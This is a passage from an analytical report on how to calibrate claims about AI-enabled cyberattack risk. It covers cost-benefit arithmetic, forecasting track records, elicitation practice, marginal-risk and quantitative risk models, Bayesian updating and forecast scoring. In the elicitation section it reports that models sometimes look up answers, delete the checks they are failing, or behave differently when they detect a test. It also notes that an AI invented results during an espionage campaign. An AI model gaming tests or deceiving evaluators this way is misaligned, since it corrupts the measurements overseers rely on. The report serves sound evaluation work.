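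Brito and Watkins avoided this mistake. Their article criticizes *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, for predicting derailed trains and clouds of chlorine gas with almost no evidence. *Cyber War* also blamed hackers for a blackout in Brazil that investigators traced to soot on the power lines' insulators. But Brito and Watkins accept the evidence of Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in June 2010, too late for the book to cover. Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which showed that software could wreck industrial machinery. They add that one case doesn't show how probable an attack on a power grid is. The first zero-day exploit that criminals built with AI likewise proved wrong anyone who had called such a thing impossible, but it didn't establish a rate to use in a threat model.

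### What a wrong estimate costs

A defender deciding whether to pay for protection can use a simple rule, assuming that the measure would prevent the whole loss:

act if chance of the loss × size of the loss > cost of the measure

Suppose a company would lose $20 million in a serious attack, and the true chance of one is 15% over the period a security measure would last. The expected loss is $3 million. One available measure costs $2 million and another costs $8 million. The company doesn't know the true chance, so it relies on an estimate, which may be too low, at 3%, or too high, at 60%.

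| Estimated chance | Estimated loss | $2 million measure | $8 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (true) | $3 million | Buy | Skip |
| 3% (deflated) | $0.6 million | Skip, at an expected cost of $1 million | Skip |
| 60% (inflated) | $12 million | Buy | Buy, at an expected cost of $5 million |

The deflated estimate makes the company skip a $2 million measure that would have saved it $3 million on average. The inflated estimate does no harm in that decision, but it leads the company to spend $8 million to prevent the same $3 million loss. So which error costs more depends on what the company is deciding.

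A measure's break-even chance is its cost divided by the loss, which is 10% for the $2 million measure and 40% for the $8 million one. A wrong estimate does damage only if it falls on the opposite side of break-even from the true chance. If the true chance is above 10%, a company that estimates 9% and one that estimates 3% both wrongly skip the $2 million measure, at the same cost. A team therefore needs enough evidence to tell whether the chance is above or below break-even, rather than a precise probability.

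An inflated estimate costs more than the table shows, for two reasons. First, few measures prevent the whole loss. If the $2 million measure would stop only half of the attacks, it would prevent $1.5 million in expected losses and wouldn't be worth buying, but a company that believes the 60% estimate will still buy it. Second, budgets are limited. Suppose the company has $8 million and faces four separate risks like this one, each with its own $2 million measure. Buying all four would prevent $12 million in expected losses. Spending the whole budget on the $8 million measure against one risk would prevent only $3 million, leaving the company $9 million worse off than if it had bought the four cheaper measures.

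A very large possible loss can justify a precaution even when the loss is unlikely. If the possible loss is $2 billion, the $2 million measure breaks even at a 0.1% chance, so even the deflated 3% estimate would justify buying it. Precaution about pandemics relies on the same arithmetic. Its weakness is that nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one.

### False alarms and lost trust

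An inflated claim can also make people discount later warnings. Suppose a manager acts on the 60% estimate, learns that the true figure was 15%, and from then on divides every warning by four. When the next adviser gives an honest estimate of 15%, the manager treats it as 3.75%, which is below the 10% line, and skips the $2 million measure. The earlier inflation thus causes a deflationary error, at a further expected cost of $1 million.

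The eight disputes produced complaints, such as Hutchins's about the ransomware paper and Brenner's about the botnet forecast, but no measurement of this effect. Brito and Watkins's own argument is a good example of it, though. They argue that US officials' false claims about Iraq's weapons should make the public wary when other officials, years later, describe a threat to the power grid from secret evidence. Their remedy, "trust but verify", is sensible, but a false alarm about one subject still lowered the credibility of warnings about a completely different one.

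Corrections don't reach everybody, either. President Bush eventually said there was no evidence that Saddam Hussein had been involved in the 11 September attacks, but in 2006 more than 40% of Americans surveyed still believed he had been. A discredited claim can therefore leave much of the public too frightened while the specialists who followed the correction become too sceptical.

People also mistake accurate warnings for false alarms. If the chance of an attack in a given period is 15%, then 85% of the time nothing happens. A manager who concludes from one quiet period that the adviser exaggerated the risk has misread the forecast. Checking whether 15% was right requires collecting many forecasts made at about that level and seeing how often the events occurred. Forecasters call the match between predicted and actual frequencies calibration.

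### Forecasting records

Recent forecasts have clearly tended to underestimate AI capability. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, and AI experts had done better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

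Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports similar results from an older tournament, held in 2022. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. The forecasters were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology.

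Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better, but even they underestimated AI's hacking scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were very close on two of five benchmarks and too high on one, which tests software repair. On Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks, the median forecast was 62%, but the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend, while others assumed companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would draw scrutiny.

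Forecasts can also overestimate the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superhuman within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as it had described, which they later revised to about 75%.

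People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its harm, because harm depends on adoption and successful attacks as well as capability. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, even though the models had improved much faster than they expected.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record shows the same split. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote an essay that correctly anticipated chatbots, AI agents and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026, but it also predicted a flood of AI propaganda. "I think I basically missed this," he says in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), though he adds that outsiders can't see enough of what bot operators do to be sure. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that such forecasters generally do better on capability than on politics and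 culture, which trend lines don't predict. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how much long-term risk they saw. Being right about benchmarks therefore doesn't give anyone much authority on catastrophe, whether they expect one or not.

However, forecasters underestimated sales as well as test scores. Epoch AI's group expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Most paying customers are not criminals, but this underestimate is a reason to doubt the assumption that a useful capability will take years to spread.

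It is a matter of judgement how much a surprise in capability should change an estimate of harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates from four leading AI models. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, defined as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, was 0.47%. On the assumption that AI would improve more than they expected over the next six months, their estimates rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.67%. These estimates come from only four models, but the increase is much smaller than it would need to be to justify concluding that disaster is coming because AI beat a forecast.

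Human experts have not converged on the harm either. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* cites a panel of experts who put the chance of a catastrophe of about that size by 2030 at 0.3%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, used a much lower bar, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses (ten times the damage NotPetya did). The experts thought that if current practices continued, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one would reach it would be more than 85%. They aren't independent, so the implied chance is lower.

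The record gives threat modelers good reason to expect a hacking capability earlier than the consensus date, but it doesn't show how much to multiply the losses by.

### Do basic defences make calibration unnecessary?

A security manager could object that these errors matter little, because sceptics and alarmists recommend largely the same defences, such as strong logins and prompt patching, which protect a company whoever is right. CSIS provides good support for this view, reporting that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that weaknesses in how organizations manage accounts and passwords played a material part in almost 90% of the cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated.

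Under the decision rule, the objection holds when all the competing estimates lead to the same choice. A login upgrade that costs $400,000 and would prevent a $20 million loss breaks even if the chance of that loss is 2%. The estimates of 3%, 15% and 60% are all higher than that, so the upgrade is worth buying under any of them, and arguing over them is a waste of time. Many small companies still have several such purchases to make, and for them the objection is close to decisive.

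Once a company has the cheap security measures in place, it still has to decide how fast to patch, because "patch promptly" could mean within a month or within a day. Suppose it gets 200 urgent patches a year, and installing each one within a day costs an extra $10,000 in night work and interrupted service, or $2 million a year in total. If slow patching carries a 15% yearly chance of a $20 million loss, the faster schedule is worth paying for. At 3%, it isn't. That probability depends partly on how quickly attackers can turn a patch into an exploit, which in turn depends on AI capability.

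CSIS's own advice relies on claims of this kind. It calls rapid patching an "operational necessity" because attackers now begin scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its announcement. It also says that if models like Mythos can find many small flaws, defenders can no longer expect to patch them all in time and should divide up their networks so that one break-in doesn't spread. The estimate of what AI can do therefore changes which defences to fund first, even though the list of basic defences may stay the same.

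Staffing is similar. One person working 40 hours a week leaves 128 hours uncovered, and filling them takes about four more people once holidays are included. At $200,000 each, they would cost $800,000 a year, which is worth paying if a night shift would prevent at least a 4% annual chance of a $20 million loss. The night shift prevents very little if intruders need several days to find and copy the important data, because a team that works office hours may catch them. It could prevent a lot if the whole job takes a few hours, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. A manager who believes the deflated 3% estimate would leave the nights uncovered, when the true figure of 15% would have led them to hire.

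The decision to release a model depends most on calibration, because the developer can't rely on everyone else's basic defences when many hospitals and small companies will not have patched. If it overestimates the danger, it withholds a tool that defenders could have used to find their own flaws. If it underestimates the danger and lets people download the model, it can't get the copies back. Governments may end up making some of these decisions, and basic security advice, such as using strong passwords, won't help them decide. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked experts when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

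## Methods for matching claims to measured capability

To get well-calibrated estimates, a security team or AI developer should first write each claim in a form that someone could check, because even a careful risk model can't make up for a vague claim. The team or developer can then measure the capability, compare it with the tools attackers already have, estimate the risk, check that estimate against real attacks, and revise it.

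### Writing a claim that someone can check

A checkable claim states the model, date, task, tools, budget, success rate per try and defences in place, and includes a comparison without AI. The claim "AI agents can hack real software by themselves" gives none of these details. The table lists them for the 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, which produced the 87% headline figure.

| Detail | What the 2024 results support |
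|---|---|
| Model and date | GPT-4, April 2024 |
| Task | Exploit 15 known flaws, given the public description of each |
| Tools and budget | Web search, a command line and file editing; five tries per flaw at about $3.52 each |
| Success rate | 40% per try; 13 of 15 flaws at least once in five tries |
| Defences | None; the targets were isolated copies |
| Comparison without AI | An assumed half hour of expert work, which nobody timed |

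The row on tools points to Rohlf's main objection, and the last row to the weakness of the cost comparison.

Official bodies have begun to standardize such reporting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft guide from January 2026 that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. Tests of chemical and biological ability are harder to report because the details could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, recommends that developers keep sensitive details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

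People can drop the conditions from a well-written claim when they repeat it, as they did with the 54% phishing figure. Precise wording also doesn't make a claim true, as the 80.83% ransomware figure showed.

### Getting the best from a model

A model's score depends partly on the tester. Rewording the instructions, fixing a faulty tool or allowing more time to reason can raise the score. Testers call this work elicitation. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on elicitation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

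The guidance suggests dividing the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves, 70–80% for trying out prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Tuning and scoring on the same questions is "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this work. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 50 prompts on the same 20 questions. If the results vary only by chance, the best prompt will probably score 50% or more. The same prompt would score about 30% on a fresh set of questions.

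The testing budget also affects what a test finds. Claude Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in one of about a thousand runs. A tester who could afford only ten of those runs would have had about a 1% chance of seeing the successful one.

A failed test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model's true success rate is 5% per try, it will fail ten tries in a row 60% of the time. A tester may then report that the model can't do the task, but an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 99% chance of at least one success. A fair report would be "no successes in ten tries at this budget".

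People can also use the lower-bound argument to justify any fear, because a model might always do better with more effort. One remedy is to report scores at several token budgets. If a model solves 20% of tasks with one million tokens, 31% with ten million and 32% with 100 million, more tokens alone probably won't raise the score much. If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, evaluators should state that in the report.

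Scores can also be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes find answers online or in solution files left in the test system, or delete the checks they are failing. They may also behave differently when they detect a test. Testers therefore have to read the records of what the model did, including on tasks it passed. The guidance leaves out uplift studies and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, so it covers only part of what testers need to judge hacking ability.

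### Comparing with the tools attackers already have

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI, as the biology trials did. Such trials can test only existing models, and they cannot include some attackers. For example, Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets.

Sayash Kapoor, one of the two researchers who analysed the 2024 election deepfakes, worked with a larger group on a method that doesn't require a trial. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies it to models that anyone can download. It asks about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. The analyst works through six steps:

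1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For example, a 2023 study of spear phishing did not cover existing defences or show any marginal risk. They note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish by itself that a model has increased the risk.

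They also worked through two cases themselves. They found that open models had already added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes, and defenders could use AI too. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for such searches.

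Under the sixth step, the analysis recorded an assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, models were finding thousands of serious flaws. The "low" rating depended on that assumption, so the analysis needs to be redone before anyone relies on the rating.

The choice of baseline is the method's weak point. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many AI companies compare a new model with earlier AI rather than with people working without AI. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds no more than 25% to the risk from the previous one. Five models in a row that each add 20% will all pass, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.5. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline without AI would reveal the total increase, but such baselines are getting harder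 to find because fewer attackers work without AI.

### Turning a test score into an estimate of harm

Two papers from December 2025 tackle the step from capability to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a general method, and a companion paper applies it to the nine kinds of cyberattack mentioned at the start of this report. The method has six steps:

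1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The researchers dropped duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as a hobbyist attacking a power grid, and cases where they expected AI to make a negligible difference.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents and expert review.
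4. Choose a benchmark for each factor and rank its tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, the ranking uses the time the fastest human team needed.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by computer. The program draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

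An expert might put the chance of breaking into a company at 10% without AI, 15% if AI can solve a benchmark task of medium difficulty, and 30% if it can solve the hardest one. When a new model comes out, its score shows which estimate to use.

The fifth step takes the most work. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The ransomware scenario that human experts assessed had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert could have to give 50 sets of numbers per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists to find nine who would take part. Only the simulated experts, all created with Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed the other eight scenarios.

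With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had already excluded cases where they expected little effect, so this result doesn't show that AI worsens the same share of all cyberattacks. The largest increase was in simple phishing, but the two benchmarks are a poor guide to phishing because they test hacking skills and contain nothing on deceiving people.

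The estimated risk fell in two scenarios: espionage by the most capable state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. This is plausible, since Claude had invented results during the 2025 espionage campaign. But Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average if the baseline includes a few enormous losses. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the average as:

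average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $10 million but could be anything from $1 million to $100 million, with an average of $23.5 million. If a simulated expert only narrows the range, to between $5 million and $20 million, the average falls by more than half, to $10.8 million, even though the most likely damage is still $10 million. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

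The models also omit defenders' reactions and assume that attackers can get around every safeguard. Using a language model to estimate the danger from language models also risks circular reasoning. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, take that problem seriously but don't rule out the practice, because human experts are scarce and expensive.

Even rough numbers have an advantage over words like "significant", because they can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in yearly damage and the recorded damage doesn't change, its makers know to review it. Rough numbers may also be good enough to rank defenses. Two models can give very different estimates of total losses and still both predict that faster patching would prevent more of them than staff training, which may be all a company needs to know.

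### Updating an estimate with a Bayesian network

A company also needs a way to update its estimate when something relevant happens. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which facts influence which. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states. When someone learns the state of one node, the network recalculates the probabilities for the others.

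A small invented network has three nodes. The first is whether attackers are using AI to build exploits on a large scale, and a company starts by giving this a 20% chance. Arrows lead from it to the other two nodes, whose probabilities depend on it:

| Node | If attackers use AI on a large scale | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit appears within a day of a given patch | 60% | 15% |
| The company suffers a serious breach this year | 15% | 3% |

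At the start, the chance of a breach is 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 3%, or 5.4%. Then an exploit appears within a day of a patch. The new probability that attackers are using AI on a large scale is:

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.50

The chance of a breach rises to 0.50 × 15% + 0.50 × 3%, or 9%. When another exploit appears within a day of a second patch, the same calculation raises the 50% to 80%, and the chance of a breach rises to 12.6%. A $2 million measure that would prevent a $20 million breach breaks even when the chance of a breach is 10%, so it is worth buying only after the second exploit. If no exploit had appeared within a day of the first patch, the initial 20% would have fallen to about 11%.

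The second update is valid only if the second exploit is separate evidence. If both news reports describe the same exploit, the company should count it once and stay at 9%. Double counting is easy when many outlets repeat one finding, as they did with the 54% phishing figure.

Any network gives poor estimates if its inputs are poor. The phishing example in Jackson and colleagues' proposal cites Anti-Phishing Working Group counts showing a 311% rise in recorded attacks between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. But the count had already reached about 1.6 million in early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the 2025 figure was roughly 30% lower. A network that treated the 311% rise as the effect of AI would greatly overstate the threat. Jackson and colleagues do warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand, and they recommend combining several kinds of source.

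Bayesian networks also have structural limits. The arrows can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The number of estimates a node needs also doubles with each yes-or-no fact it depends on, so five facts require probabilities for 32 combinations and ten require 1,024. Several of the workshop's experts doubted that such detail was worth having when the data are so poor.

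### Checking the estimate against incidents

CISA, the FBI, Verizon and the AI companies all record attacks, each for its own purpose, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker collects reported cases of harm involving AI, but there is still no common practice. NIST (2026) reviewed how organizations monitor AI systems after release and noted repeated calls for guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

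Investigators attribute an attack to AI using prompts, agent logs, or the style of the code. An AI company can read what an attacker typed into its model, which is strong evidence of use, but it can't see prompts to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. Analysts sometimes find an AI agent's logs on a criminal's server, as Trend Micro did in the dental clinic case, but only when the criminal is careless. Without prompts or logs, they may have to rely on the style of the code, which is weaker evidence, as Google did with the criminals' zero-day.

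Suppose investigators examine 100 attacks and label 10 as AI-assisted. If they make no mistakes, the true number is 10. If they recognize only a quarter of the AI-assisted attacks but never mislabel an ordinary one, the true number is 40. If they recognize only a quarter and also mislabel 5% of the ordinary attacks, it is 25. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how often investigators miss AI use and how often they report it where there was none.

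Failed attacks are even harder to count. Attackers rarely describe their failures, and victims can report only the attempts they notice. Without the number of attempts, it is hard to check the chance of success in any risk model. The workshop's experts added that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did. Incident data are therefore good enough to detect a very large error, such as a predicted tenfold rise that never happens, but not to tell whether AI has raised losses by 10% or 30%.

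### Recording forecasts and scoring them

Scoring requires a record of the probability someone gave before the outcome was known. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Two invented analysts each make two forecasts for the coming year:

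| Event | Happened? | Sceptic's forecast | Sceptic's score | Alarmist's forecast | Alarmist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a zero-day built with AI | Yes | 10% | (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 | 70% | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| An AI-run botnet reaches a million computers | No | 5% | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 | 60% | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.41 | | 0.23 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The alarmist did only slightly better than that and the sceptic did worse, but the sceptic's forecast about the botnet was much better than the alarmist's. A team that kept separate scores for capability and harm would learn whom to consult about each, though it would need dozens of forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

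Brier scores are of little help in judging forecasts of very rare events. If one expert gives a disaster a 0.1% chance this year, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen, both scores are almost zero. It could take centuries without a disaster to show which expert was right, so Brier scores can't settle disputes about the risk of engineered pandemics.

Each estimate also needs a review date and a list of events that would prompt an earlier review. A company might review its patching schedule every three months, and immediately if exploits start to appear within a day of a patch. AI companies set similar triggers for their own safeguards, but Jackson and colleagues found that many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "material". Some are more specific. Magic, an AI coding company, chose a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find new zero-days or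 break critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's policy proposed a trigger for AI that more than doubled the productivity of people doing key hacking tasks, but the company later removed that trigger.

A numerical trigger is easier to enforce, but treating it as a sharp line between safe and dangerous overlooks models that fall just short of it. Under a tenfold rule, a model that cuts an attacker's costs by a factor of nine would trigger nothing. Attaching a probability to the estimate helps, because a company can then act when there is, say, a 20% chance that the model has already passed the line.

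### Security and safety researchers

Computer security specialists have better evidence about attackers. They have shared catalogues of techniques, long experience with real intrusions, and methods for estimating losses in money, such as the FAIR Institute's. That experience let Beaumont and Hutchins see at once that the ransomware percentage was implausible. But Jackson and colleagues point out that these methods assume human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable, whereas models now improve within months.

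AI safety researchers are better at measuring models early and thinking about attacks that have no precedent. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on whole simulated attacks well before the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI. The weakness of this work, according to the workshop report, is that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk still describes scenarios without giving their probabilities. Few people know both fields well, so the two groups have reason to review each other's estimates.

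### Whether the methods improve decisions

Measurements have changed some decisions. Anthropic tightened its safeguards after its own biology trials, and the NCSC urged faster patching on the day the UK AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results. Neither case shows that the measurement improved the decision. Jackson and colleagues report that their experts considered the checking of risk models one of the least developed parts of the field.

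Progress in older fields is somewhat encouraging. Nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment over decades, and weather forecasters have improved their probabilities by averaging several models. But forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather every day, while testing a model of catastrophic AI risk in the same way would require many catastrophes.

Phishing and software patching are a better place to start because companies deal with both every week. A large company could have half of its security teams use written claims, numerical estimates and scored forecasts for a year while the other half worked as before. It could then compare how quickly each half fixed the flaws that attackers went on to exploit.
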